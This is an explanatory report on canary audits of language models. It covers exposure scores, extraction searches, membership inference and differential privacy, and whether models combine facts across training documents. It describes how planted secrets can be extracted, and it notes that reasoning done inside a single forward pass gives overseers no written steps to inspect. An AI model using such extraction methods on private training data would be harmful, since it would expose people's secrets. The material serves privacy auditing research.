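# Using planted canaries to test whether trained models combine information from separate documents

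## What canaries are, and what it means to combine documents

In research on machine learning and privacy, a canary is an invented record that contains a randomly chosen secret. Researchers add it to a model's training data and later test whether the trained model reveals the secret. The name refers to the canary in a coal mine. Canaries work well for measuring how much a model retains of a single record. In principle, they could also help test whether a model can combine two or more records to produce information that none of them contains, but their design would have to change.

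### How a model learns from documents

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. After "Mary had a little", for example, a model might give "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018, *The Secret Sharer*). Training compares such predictions with the tokens that actually follow, one small batch of examples at a time, and adjusts every weight slightly to make those tokens more probable.

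The network stores no copy or index of the documents it is trained on. Each batch leaves behind only changes to the weights. So unless two documents appear in the same stretch of training text, their information can be combined only in the weights, or later, when someone asks the model a question.

*SoK: Memorization in General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023) describes the stages in which developers train a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from prompts paired with responses, and a further stage adjusts it towards answers that people rate highly. For an experimenter, pretraining and fine-tuning differ largely in cost. Fine-tuning an existing model is cheap enough to repeat with different planted records, but pretraining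 usually isn't. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) avoided this expense in *Train Once, Answer All* by running ten experiments inside a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens.

A trained model can answer a question with or without first writing out its reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model can write that Swift was born in 1989, then that Camilo José Cela won in 1989, and then give his name. If it instead gives the name with no written reasoning (often called a chain of thought) before it, that is an immediate answer, and nobody can see how the model reached it.

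### A planted secret

Carlini and colleagues added one sentence, "The random number is 281265017", to a small collection of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to that sentence and to versions with other digits. The model gave the planted number the highest probability. Most of the next most likely numbers were very similar to it, such as 281265117, which differs in one digit.

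This test is informative because the secret is drawn at random. Anyone can complete "Mary had a little", but their answer doesn't show which document they learned it from. Knowing English or finance gives no reason to prefer 281265017 to 281265018, so if a trained model rates the first as far more likely than nearly all its alternatives, the planted sentence is the reason. Carlini and colleagues convert the secret's rank among the alternatives into a score in bits, which they call exposure.

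Developers and researchers still work this way. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models at OpenAI on emails that end in an invented sender's four-digit code, then ranked the true code among all 10,000 possibilities. They also note that Google's PaLM 2 release included tests for the recovery of planted canaries. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), a language model writes canaries that are unique but blend in with a real archive of corporate email.

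Each of these records is self-contained. The email, for example, includes both the sender's name and the code. An auditor who finds high exposure learns that the model memorized that record, but not whether it can combine information from separate records.

### Three ways to combine documents

In this report, cross-document integration means that a model uses a conclusion that follows from several training documents together but from none of them alone. The term covers quite different processes, and a test that suits one can miss another. The examples below concern an invented woman, and "surface pooling" and "chaining" are working labels rather than established terms.

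**Surface pooling.** Near-copies of a passage strengthen one memorized string.

> Document 1: "Reminder: Ilse Varga's door code is 4471, do not share it."
> Document 2: "NB Ilse Varga's door code is 4471, please do not share."

After training on both documents, the model may complete "Ilse Varga's door code is" with more confidence than if it had trained on either one alone. This involves no reasoning, and it is a borderline case of integration because either document gives the whole code away. A case clearly meets the definition only when the model produces a string that no document contains in full. This does happen. Bordt and Pawelczyk, repeating an earlier experiment, found that their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none had appeared word for word in its training data.

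**Chaining.** One document links A to B, and another links B to C.

> Document 1: "Ilse Varga works for Tarn Optics."
> Document 2: "Tarn Optics has its only office in Turku."

"Where is Ilse Varga's employer based?" is a two-hop question. Answering it requires both documents, and the question does not name Tarn Optics, the bridge entity that connects them. Hartmann and colleagues give a similar example, in which A is a student of B in one document and B is a professor at university X in another. A model that can reason will then answer that A studies at X. They also warn, and this applies to every experiment of this kind, that a correct answer does not show whether the model reasoned, memorized the answer from somewhere else, or made up something plausible that happened to be right.

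**Induction.** Many observations imply a fact that no document states.

> Document 1: "On Monday Ilse Varga caught the 7:10 tram at Harbour Square."
> Document 2: "On Thursday Ilse Varga collected a parcel from the Harbour Square kiosk."

Two such sentences are weak evidence that she lives near Harbour Square, but fifty would make it fairly likely. In the chaining example, the conclusion can't be reached without both documents, whereas here removing any one of the fifty sentences would hardly change it. The conclusion is also only probable. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained models on observations like these, including the distances from an unnamed city to known ones, and the models could often state the hidden fact.

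Much of the existing research on chaining and induction is called out-of-context reasoning. Evans defines this as a model reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window, the text the model is processing. So neither the premises nor the steps appear in the prompt or output. The reasoning may be logical, as with the Nobel Prize, or probabilistic. Evans notes that other definitions exist. Treutlein and colleagues, for example, define a narrower inductive version, in which a model infers a hidden value from many indirect observations in its training data and applies it to new tasks.

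Out-of-context reasoning and cross-document integration only partly overlap. Surface pooling takes no reasoning, so it falls outside Evans's definition of out-of-context reasoning. That definition also does not require the facts to come from separate documents. Some web page may well list Taylor Swift's birth year beside that year's Nobel laureates, and Evans acknowledges that researchers often do not know for sure whether a model reasoned or remembered. Evans thinks memorization is unlikely in the Swift case, but an audit needs stronger evidence. This is much of the appeal of planted facts, because the auditor controls every place they appear in the training data.

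### Where the combining happens

Information from separate documents can come together at three points, and each is a worry for a different person.

Models can combine documents during training. As the network learns to predict many observations, its weights may come to encode the fact that explains them all. Evans suggests this happens in some of the inductive cases, where learning amounts to finding a compact way to store the data. Treutlein and colleagues have indirect evidence for it. Their models did much better after fine-tuning on the documents than with up to 200 of the same documents in the prompt, so it is unlikely that the models were recalling examples and working out the answer on the spot. This matters most to whoever approves the training data or decides to publish the weights, because after training the conclusion is already in the model, and people who download the weights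 can run them without the developer's filters on prompts or outputs.

It can also happen inside one forward pass, a single run of the network from the input text to the probabilities for the next token. Evans presumes that this is how a model gives an immediate answer to the Taylor Swift question: it retrieves the year and then the laureate within the same computation. Here the exposed party is the auditor who supervises a deployed model by reading its written reasoning, since there is nothing to read. The distinction should also matter to anyone trying to remove knowledge from a model. If two facts meet only when someone asks, deleting one of them ought to break the conclusion. If training has already fused them, the conclusion may survive the deletion. (That is an inference from the two mechanisms and not a published result.)

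Finally, a model can combine the facts through written reasoning at test time. It recalls one fact, writes it down, then recalls the next and connects them. Evans's definition excludes this, but it is still cross-document integration because the facts come from separate training documents and the prompt supplies neither. A privacy officer who wants to know what a customer could get out of the product should test this case, and has little reason to care which mechanism combined the facts. A test that forbids written reasoning may understate what users can extract, but it is needed to show what the model can do without it. Written steps also give a monitor something to inspect.

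### Why it matters whether models do this

One motive comes from privacy and is much older than language models. Denning and Schlörer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, describe an electrical engineering department with a single female professor. If someone publishes the total salary of all the professors and the total for the men, each figure looks innocuous because it covers a group, but subtracting the second from the first reveals the woman's salary. Computer scientists call this the inference problem. A rule that checks each release separately would allow both totals, because neither contains her salary. Some of the remedies that Denning and Schlörer survey therefore record earlier queries and check whether a new answer, combined with the old ones, would reveal an individual's information.

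Intelligence agencies call the same difficulty the mosaic theory. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, describes its premise as the idea that items of little or no use by themselves can become significant when combined. Kent's *The Yale Report* describes a famous American test, which produced a 627-page estimate of the country's combat forces as of September 1951. According to Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, that exercise reproduced most of a classified order of battle (the list of a military's units and strength) from public sources alone. US agencies have since invoked the theory to refuse requests for records. Critics reply that by this reasoning almost any record could belong to some mosaic. They have a point, because the claim is easy to make and hard to check unless someone measures what the combination reveals.

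Legal scholars have begun to apply the idea to AI. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, call a privacy harm compositional when every step towards it is lawful and necessary, but the outcome still violates the norms of the setting in which the person first shared the information. In their example, a cancer survivor confides in a chatbot, which later helps with an insurance form. The chatbot mentions regular hospital follow-ups but not cancer, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. The information here passes through the chatbot's memory feature, not through training data. But a reviewer, like the guardian of the salary tables, can correctly approve each step and still miss the harm.

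Measurement has lagged. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that research on indirect inference of personal attributes makes up 5.8% of the published work it covers. The existing measurements are also easy to misread. Al Ameen tested six systems, four of them language models, on 128 questions about the private affairs of sixteen invented firms, using only the firms' public records. Guessing the most common answer accounted for most of every system's score. Tests of combination that use facts about real people are likely to have the same problem, probably to a greater degree.

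The other motive is concern about hazardous knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that frontier developers increasingly filter dangerous material out of their pretraining data. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which targets knowledge related to biological threats, first counts the blocklisted terms in each document. Documents with two or fewer, 91.58% of the pretraining collection, pass without further checks. This is reasonable if the dangerous documents discuss the hazard at length, but it offers little protection against a fact that many ordinary documents jointly imply. A filter that judges whole documents can also miss explicit statements. Experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggest that models learn capabilities from short passages, which such a filter can catch only by also discarding a lot of the harmless text around them.

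Treutlein and colleagues raise the harder case, in which a developer has removed every explicit statement of a dangerous fact but evidence for it remains, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. How far current models could reconstruct such a fact is an open question. The models in that study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were unreliable at complicated structures, but they are several generations old.

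### No canary audit of integration yet

A search of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no published canary audit that tests whether models combine information from separate documents. Such an audit would need a secret drawn at random, a fixed list of alternatives to rank it against, and a set of training documents that together imply the secret but don't individually contain it.

Several studies have some of these elements. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted canaries and facts about invented entities in the same pretraining run, but did not test whether the model could combine them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tests a pure case of chaining by asking models questions such as the birthday of an invented person's friend, and scores them by the share of correct answers. Al Ameen planted facts to know exactly which answers the records support,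 but the models read those records in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues came close on induction, using hidden facts that no training document states. However, their hidden cities were five famous ones, including Paris and Tokyo, and a model can guess Paris far more easily than a number such as 281265017.

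## How exposure turns a planted secret into a measurement

Carlini and colleagues' exposure score expresses a planted secret's rank among its alternatives on a logarithmic scale. To compute it, an auditor has to prepare before training begins.

### From a blank to a number of bits

The auditor starts with a format, a fixed piece of text with a blank in it, such as "The random number is" followed by nine empty digit places. The values that could fill the blank form the candidate set, R, which has a billion members in this example. The auditor picks one uniformly at random and inserts the completed sentence into the training data a chosen number of times, called the dose. An audit with many canaries can insert some once and others hundreds of times to measure how memorization grows with repetition.

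The next step is training. Carlini and colleagues recommend training a test model with exactly the settings planned for the final one, because those settings affect how much a model memorizes. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* recommends planting the canaries in the run that produces the final model. This avoids a second run, and the audit then measures the model that people will use.

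After training, the auditor scores every candidate by its log-perplexity, the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's probabilities:

> log-perplexity(x₁ … xₙ) = −log₂ Pr(x₁ … xₙ) = Σᵢ −log₂ Pr(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the cost of one token given the tokens before it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, they cost 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the log-perplexity is 6. A low score means that the model makes the text probable. The last two steps are to rank the secret and convert the rank to bits:

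> rank(secret) = the number of candidates, including the secret, whose log-perplexity is no higher than the secret's
>
> exposure(secret) = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank(secret)

With a billion candidates, exposure runs from 0 bits for last place to 29.9 bits for first. Each halving of the rank adds one bit, so a secret ranked thousandth has an exposure of 19.9 bits.

Carlini and colleagues enumerated all the candidates for the sentence "The random number is 281265017". These were the nine most probable. The right-hand column is calculated from their scores as 2 raised to the difference in bits.

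| Candidate | Log-perplexity (bits) | Times less probable than the planted number |
|---|---|---|
| 281265017 (planted) | 14.63 | – |
| 281265117 | 18.56 | 15 |
| 281265011 | 19.01 | 21 |
| 286265117 | 20.65 | 65 |
| 528126501 | 20.88 | 76 |
| 281266511 | 20.99 | 82 |
| 287265017 | 20.99 | 82 |
| 281265111 | 21.16 | 92 |
| 281265010 | 21.36 | 106 |

The planted number has rank 1, so it has the maximum exposure. Even 528126501, which looks different, is the planted number shifted one place to the right with a 5 in front.

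The formula comes from counting guesses. Someone without the model, trying candidates in random order, needs about |R|/2 attempts on average. Someone with the model can try the most probable candidates first, and needs as many attempts as the secret's rank. The logarithm of the ratio of these counts is log₂ |R| − log₂ rank − 1, and Carlini and colleagues drop the final 1 for convenience. Here the model reduces the expected number of guesses from about 500 million to one.

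### Why the secret has to be random

Exposure uses a ranking because the planted sentence's log-perplexity, though simpler to report, mixes what the model learned from that sentence with what it learned about language in general. A natural phrase that was not in the training data can therefore score better than an odd one that was. Comparing candidates that differ only in the blank removes most of this effect. The model may still favor some numbers, such as those with repeated digits, so the planted number is drawn at random to keep that preference from systematically biasing its rank.

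Ideally, the auditor would compare the model with a second one trained on the same data without the canary. For a large commercial model, nobody outside the company can do this, and the company can rarely afford to. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that most attempts to prove that a developer used someone's data fail for lack of this comparison. They make an exception for random canaries. If the canary had no effect on the model, the model may still rank some candidates above others, but the ranking doesn't depend on which one the auditor drew. At most k candidates can occupy the first k places, so the chance that the auditor drew one of them is at most k/|R|. This bound follows from the random draw alone, so the auditor needs only one trained model.

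An unlearned canary has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵇ of reaching an exposure of b bits or more. This follows by substitution from the bound that Zhang and colleagues state for ranks. A single unlearned canary would therefore reach ten bits by chance at most one time in 1,024.

The argument also requires that the secret reach the model only through the planted text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list, and that a developer then removed every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because publishing the books led to reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan pages that repeat the name and remain in the data.

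Both conditions look achievable for a secret that no single document contains. The auditor could draw the combined secret at random and write every document that bears on it. A high rank would then show that the planted documents caused the preference, but not how the model combined them or whether one of them revealed the secret on its own. This extends the published argument, which concerns a single planted text.

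### The reading when nothing was learned

If a model has learned nothing about a canary, the secret is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranked list. Half the time it lands in the top half, where exposure is at least 1 bit, and a quarter of the time it lands in the top quarter, where exposure is at least 2 bits. The median exposure for such a model is therefore 1 bit, not zero, and the 75th percentile is 2 bits.

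The mean is higher, because a few lucky canaries score a lot. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, works it out by averaging over all possible ranks. For n candidates this gives

> mean exposure = log₂ n − (1/n) log₂ (n!) ≈ 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits

where the approximation is Stirling's formula for large factorials. In small candidate sets the mean falls short of this limit. The exact sum gives 1.40 for a hundred candidates and only 1.14 for ten.

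Jagielski prefers to report the median because outliers are common in canary experiments. Confusing the chance level for a median with the chance level for a mean can make an unlearned canary look slightly memorized. In *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) fine-tuned small models on records of software vulnerabilities and ranked each canary among 101 candidates. They put the chance level at about 1 bit, which is right for a median, but their main results are means, for which chance is 1.40 bits. Two of their models averaged 1.24 and 1.38 bits in one training setup, which is what chance would produce.

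The exposure of a single canary is also noisy. Among 64 canaries that a model has not learned, on average one will reach an exposure of 6 bits. An auditor who plants many canaries and reports only the most exposed one will therefore nearly always find one that appears memorized, even if the model learned none of them.

### Candidate sets too large to enumerate

Scoring a billion candidates with a small model is feasible, but Carlini and colleagues estimated that trying every sixteen-digit credit card number would take 4,100 years on one graphics processor. They give two ways to approximate exposure without scoring every candidate.

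One way to estimate exposure is to sample candidates at random. Exposure equals −log₂ of the fraction of candidates that score at least as well as the secret, so if 20 out of 1,000 sampled candidates match or beat the secret, the fraction is about 2% and the exposure about 5.6 bits. Sampling works badly for the secrets of most interest, because when no sampled candidate matches or beats the secret, the auditor learns only that it ranks somewhere near the top.

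The other way is to fit a curve. The auditor plots the log-perplexities of a sample of candidates, fits a skew-normal distribution (a bell curve that can lean to one side), and calculates how much of the curve lies below the secret's score:

> exposure ≈ −log₂ ∫ ρ(x) dx, from 0 to the secret's log-perplexity

Here ρ is the fitted curve. For the nine-digit canary, it matched the true distribution so closely that a standard test on a million samples did not detect a difference. The estimate has no upper limit, so it can distinguish a secret that barely ranks first from one that ranks first by a wide margin. However, it extrapolates into a tail where the sample has few or no points, and a good fit in the middle of a distribution is weak evidence of a good fit in the tail. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026)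 found that sampling and curve fitting performed similarly in a benchmark with 256 withheld canaries, and they used sampling because it needed less computation.

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether secrets with high exposure could be extracted in practice. Their search builds candidate secrets one token at a time, always extending the partial string to which the model assigns the highest probability. It found the nine-digit canary in about 100,000 queries to the model, compared with a billion for a full enumeration. Across many models with about 2³⁰ candidates, extraction always worked above an exposure of 33 and never below 31. Exact exposure cannot exceed 30 with that many candidates, but the curve-fitting estimate can. In general, extraction becomes feasible when exposure reaches roughly log₂ |R|, the value at which the secret is the most probable candidate.

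### What the early experiments found

The experiments in *The Secret Sharer* settled some questions about when memorization happens, although the models are tiny and outdated by present standards. In the first experiment, Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to the Penn Treebank, a 5-megabyte collection of financial news. They trained a character-by-character model with about 600,000 weights and stopped before it began to overfit. Given the sentence up to "078-", the model completed the number correctly, even when it simply took the most probable character at each step.

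The model was too small to have stored the whole dataset. The researchers compressed its weights to a quarter of their size, about 0.6 megabytes, while the compressed text took up 1.7 megabytes. After this compression, the random-number canary they had planted was still the most probable candidate.

They also tested the usual remedies for overfitting. Early stopping ends training when performance on unseen text stops improving. In a run on 5% of the Penn Treebank, that point came after ten passes through the data, which was also when the canary's exposure peaked. In another run, the canary had already reached 8 bits after three passes. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no significant difference at rates that preserved accuracy. Nor did weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Models seem to pick up rare details while still learning the general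 patterns, so methods aimed at the later stage of overfitting act too late to prevent this.

Differentially private training did work. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the outcome of a computation. A training procedure satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

> Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

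A small ε means strong protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The training algorithm provides this protection by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding random noise. Without it, Carlini and colleagues measured an exposure of 31 and could extract the canary. With it, exposure was 1.1 at ε = 0.65 and only 2.8 at ε = 1,000,000,000, a value at which the formal guarantee is meaningless. Each measurement comes from a single canary, and a canary the model hasn't learned reaches 2.8 bits about one time in seven, so chance could explain the differences among the protected models, though not the drop from 31.

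Why exposure drops is less clear. Kapelinski and Kreutz found that the private setups they tested also updated the weights only about an eighth as many times as ordinary fine-tuning. When they cut ordinary fine-tuning to the same number of updates, without noise or caps, exposure fell by about as much on average. Some of the benefit credited to private training may therefore come from making fewer updates. Fewer updates can hardly explain the older result, in which one protected model predicted ordinary text nearly as well as the unprotected one but showed almost no exposure.

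Two further experiments used real email. The Enron archive, which a US regulator released while investigating the company, contains genuine social security and credit card numbers. Carlini and colleagues trained a separate model on the messages of each employee who had sent such a number, and measured exposures between 10 and 52 bits for ten secrets. They extracted three, including a social security number with an exposure of 32 bits. They could not extract a credit card number at 36 bits, presumably because credit card numbers have millions of times more possible values.

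The other was Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish sentences in emails. Its model had trained on the messages of millions of users. The team planted phrases of random words among about a billion sequences, repeating each phrase between 1 and 10,000 times. Rare canaries left no measurable trace, and even 10,000 copies produced an exposure of only 10 bits, too little for extraction. Google could use such results to limit how much the model learned from any small group of users. The contrast with the Penn Treebank, where one sentence was enough, is an early sign of how much exposure depends on the number of copies, their timing and their wording.

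### Membership inference and differential privacy

Exposure is closely related to membership inference attacks, which predict whether a particular record was in a model's training data. An attack's true positive rate is the share of training records it correctly identifies, and its false positive rate is the share of other records it mislabels as training records. Jagielski shows that such an attack can be built directly from a set of exposure measurements.

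He uses canaries that went into the training data and references, drawn from the same distribution, that stayed out. Take the median canary's log-perplexity as a threshold, and guess that anything with a lower score was in the training data. By construction, this catches half the canaries, so the true positive rate is 1/2. If the median exposure is E, a fraction 2⁻ᴱ of the references also falls below the threshold, and this is the false positive rate. Differential privacy (with δ = 0) implies that no attack can have a ratio of true to false positive rates above e^ε. Therefore

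> ε ≥ ln( ½ ÷ 2⁻ᴱ ) = ln 2 × (E − 1)

At the chance level, E = 1, the bound is zero and the audit has detected nothing. A median exposure of 5 gives ε ≥ 2.8. If a developer had promised ε = 1, that result would be evidence that the promise was broken or that the code had a bug. Low exposure does not show that the promise was kept, because a better attack might still succeed.

Jagielski adds that the rates are estimates from samples and need a correction for sampling error. The auditor must also account for repetition, because the guarantee covers a change of only one record. If each canary appears eight times, the auditor must divide the bound by eight, which lowers it from 2.8 to 0.35.

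The same rule implies a weaker guarantee for combined information, though Jagielski does not discuss this. Differential privacy at the level of single documents was not designed to hide what many documents have in common. If a secret depends on two documents, removing it means changing two records, so the guarantee for the pair is 2ε. If fifty documents jointly imply a fact, the guarantee is 50ε, which may be no protection at all.

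Current audits often measure membership and extraction separately. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* uses 3,000 inserted and 3,000 withheld canaries. Its membership test subtracts each canary's log-probability under the original model from its log-probability under the fine-tuned model, which corrects for text that was already easy to predict. Its extraction test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a canary and checks whether it generates the next ten, then subtracts the successes on withheld canaries from those on inserted canaries.

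In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to run one of the strongest known membership inference attacks. Under typical pretraining conditions, its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that the attack scores a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, so guessing gives 0.5. Success at membership inference did not correlate with success at extraction, which justifies separating the two.

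### A rank is not a probability

Exposure measures how a secret ranks among the other possible secrets, but not how often the model will produce it. In the experiment with 281265017, the planted number ranked first among a billion candidates, yet the most probable character after "The random number is" was 0, not 2. Always picking the most probable next character would therefore have produced the wrong number from the first digit.

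Two models can have the same exposure even if they give the true code very different probabilities. Suppose there are 10,000 possible codes. One model gives the true code a probability of 90%, while the other spreads its probability almost evenly and gives the true code slightly more than 1 in 10,000. Both rank it first, so both score 13.29 bits. Carlini and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe the 10-bit canary in Smart Compose as 1,000 times more likely than a random phrase. A score of 10 bits means that about one candidate in 1,000 scored as well or better.

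For the probability itself, an auditor needs another measure. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, start from p, the probability that the model produces the exact secret in one attempt. The chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is then

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

One of their examples is a 50-token passage from the training data of Pythia 12B, an open model. The model doesn't reproduce the passage when it always chooses the most probable token, because at one position the correct token is only the second most probable. With ordinary random sampling, it produces the whole passage 16.2% of the time. Someone who sampled 14 times would have about a 90% chance of getting the passage at least once, but a test that used only the most probable token at each position would have missed this risk.

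Exposure also depends on which alternatives the auditor chooses. In a test with images, Schwarzschild and colleagues ranked each code against 19,999 others, out of 2⁴³ possible ones. A code that ranks first has an exposure of 14.29 bits, but this doesn't show how it would rank against the trillions of codes left out. *TRAP* (2026) ranks real personal details against at most 63 others of the same type from the same collection, so even a perfectly memorized detail can score no more than 6 bits. A four-digit code ranked about 156th out of 10,000 would also score about 6 bits.

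## How the design of a canary changes the reading

Two auditors can plant the same four-digit code equally often in the same training data, rank it among all 10,000 possible codes, and measure exposures as different as about 1 bit and 13 bits. Schwarzschild and colleagues found gaps of this size in October 2026 by changing the text around the code, its position in the training run, or the other canaries in the data.

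In their simplest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model to rewrite rough emails. Each training example had a prompt containing the draft and a response containing the polished version, and training corrected the model only on the response. In a canary, the response ended with the invented sender's code, such as 2893. The researchers varied whether the prompt also contained the code, but hid it when measuring exposure, which could not exceed 13.29 bits.

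### A visible code is copied, not memorized

When the training prompt contained the code, the models learned almost nothing about which code belonged to which canary. The researchers repeated the comparison on three tasks where fine-tuning makes the model more useful: classifying bank customers' questions, answering questions about financial tables, and finding buttons and fields in screenshots. The screenshot codes are longer, and their maximum exposure is 14.29 bits. These are the median exposures with the code hidden at test time:

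| Task and model | Code visible in training prompt | Code absent from training prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bank questions, GPT-OSS-20B | 1.18 bits after 64 copies | 13.29 bits after 16 copies |
| Financial tables, Qwen3-14B | 0.87 bits after 512 copies | 13.29 bits after 32 copies |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 bits after 128 copies | 14.29 bits after 4 copies |

The chance level is 1 bit, so the models memorized little or nothing from hundreds of visible copies. Yet the same models reproduced every code when it was in the prompt. When the researchers put a different code in the prompt, the banking model copied the replacement every time and the screenshot model copied it 91.2% of the time. A test that left the original code in the prompt would have shown perfect recovery from models that had not memorized it.

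The likely reason is that training changes a model only where its predictions are wrong. A pretrained model can already copy from its prompt, so it gives each digit of a visible code a probability close to 1, which leaves almost no error to correct. If the code is missing, the model starts by giving each correct digit a probability of about one in ten, and it can improve only by storing in its weights which code belongs to the sender. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a network with random starting weights might memorize even visible codes because it could not yet copy them, which would fit this explanation.

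The researchers also disguised the code in some prompts. One version wrote it in binary, so that 2893 became 00101101001101. Another kept the first digit, replaced each later digit with the last digit of its sum with the one before it, and then wrote the digits as fruit, so that 2893 became "cherry apple kiwi cherry". At doses of 16 or more, both disguises gave exposures between those for visible and absent codes in the two models the researchers compared most closely. After 64 copies, models trained without the code in the prompt could produce all 64 secrets, but models trained with a visible or disguised code could produce none once the researchers hid the code.

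The models had still learned something from the disguised codes, because they produced all 64 when given the binary string or the fruit again. They had mostly learned particular pairs rather than the conversion rule. They recovered none of 256 new codes written in binary and only four or five of 256 written as fruit, though they usually got the first digit right. So the weights can contain a fact that only a certain cue will retrieve, and a question without that cue will make the fact look unlearned.

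The copying result could also affect a test that splits a secret across two documents. If the text around one planted fact already lets the model predict it, training does little to make the model store it. The model may then fail to combine the two facts only because it never learned one of them. This is an inference from the experiments above, and nobody has tested it.

### Dose and timing

When the code is absent from the prompt, repetition raises exposure steeply. In the banking task, median exposure was 3.95 bits after four copies, 8.90 after eight and 13.29 after sixteen. With the financial tables and a different model, sixteen copies gave only 2.46 bits, while thirty-two reached the maximum. The number of copies needed to produce a clear signal may therefore differ between audits.

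Timing matters as well. In the email task, moving a canary's eight copies from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median from 3.26 to 6.80 bits. This is the familiar recency effect: the model has less time to forget what it saw late. But the effect can reverse, depending on the learning rate, which sets how much each batch changes the weights. Many developers reduce it gradually towards zero as training proceeds. In the banking task, again with eight copies, the medians were:

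| Position of the copies | Constant learning rate | Decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 bits | 8.76 bits |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 bits | 8.16 bits |
| Last fifth | 13.29 bits | 1.32 bits |

Under the decaying learning rate, late canaries presumably arrive when training can hardly change the weights. The decaying rate also started at twice the constant one, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the decay caused the reversal. The screenshot experiments are better evidence because they used matched peak rates. In all four models and every repetition, late copies still helped under a constant rate and hurt under a decaying one. Under the decaying rate, two copies 125 updates apart also gave higher exposure than two copies 16 updates apart.

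### Other canaries in the same run

A canary's exposure can depend on the doses of the other canaries in the same run, which makes it harder to find the smallest dose that a model memorizes by planting several doses together. In the email task, Schwarzschild and colleagues planted canaries at doses from 2 to 64 in one run, and those that appeared only twice scored well above chance. When they trained the same model with every canary at a dose of 2, exposure fell to the chance level. In the financial task, canaries with four copies had a median exposure of 1.07 bits when all the canaries had the same dose, and 13.29 bits, the highest possible, when some of the others appeared up to 256 times.

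The number of canary examples may explain part of this. The financial run with mixed doses contained 2,720 of them, about a tenth of its training data, compared with 128 in the run where every canary appeared four times. The researchers therefore ran a comparison that kept the number of canaries constant and changed only their order. They planted 64 canaries eight times each, with the last copies about 95% of the way through training. The last copies of a second group of 64 came either shortly before or shortly after those of the first. Moving the second group from after the first to before it raised exposure for 86% of the first group, with a median gain of 4.77 bits.

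One possible explanation is that the earlier canaries teach the model the format, which makes later ones easier to learn. To test this, the researchers replaced the second group with 512 different canaries that appeared once each. The first group's median exposure was then 1.16 bits, compared to 7.21 with the repeated group and 1.91 with no second group. This suggests that seeing the format many times is not enough to raise exposure, but the test was a single training run and the cause is still unknown.

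An auditor who reads a safe dose off a mixed run may therefore set it too low for that mixture's canaries to tell anyone about a different one. The problem would carry over to tests of combination. If an auditor plants complete, heavily repeated canaries as a comparison, they may change how well the model learns the facts it is supposed to combine. (This too is an extrapolation.)

### Planting during pretraining

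The experiments so far all used fine-tuning. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) made controlled comparisons in pretraining for *Hubble*, using about 200,000 GPU hours. Their main release has eight models with 1 or 8 billion weights, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each standard model has a "perturbed" twin whose training data also contains inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. Auditors of commercial models usually lack such pairs to compare.

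The researchers inserted each text a randomly chosen number of times, from zero to 256. They removed 7,540 ordinary documents that matched the inserted material, because otherwise they would not have known how often that material actually appeared. They then placed each text between two existing documents, as if it were another web page. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

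On nearly every task, memorization grew more slowly with repetition in the Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. In the largest model, a simple membership test on passages from little-known books had an AUC of 0.54 after one copy (guessing gives 0.5), 0.56 after four, 0.73 after sixteen and 0.996 after sixty-four. The number of copies therefore means little without the size of the corpus, and the largest Hubble corpus is still about a thirtieth the size of the one used to train Llama 3, a commercial model from 2024.

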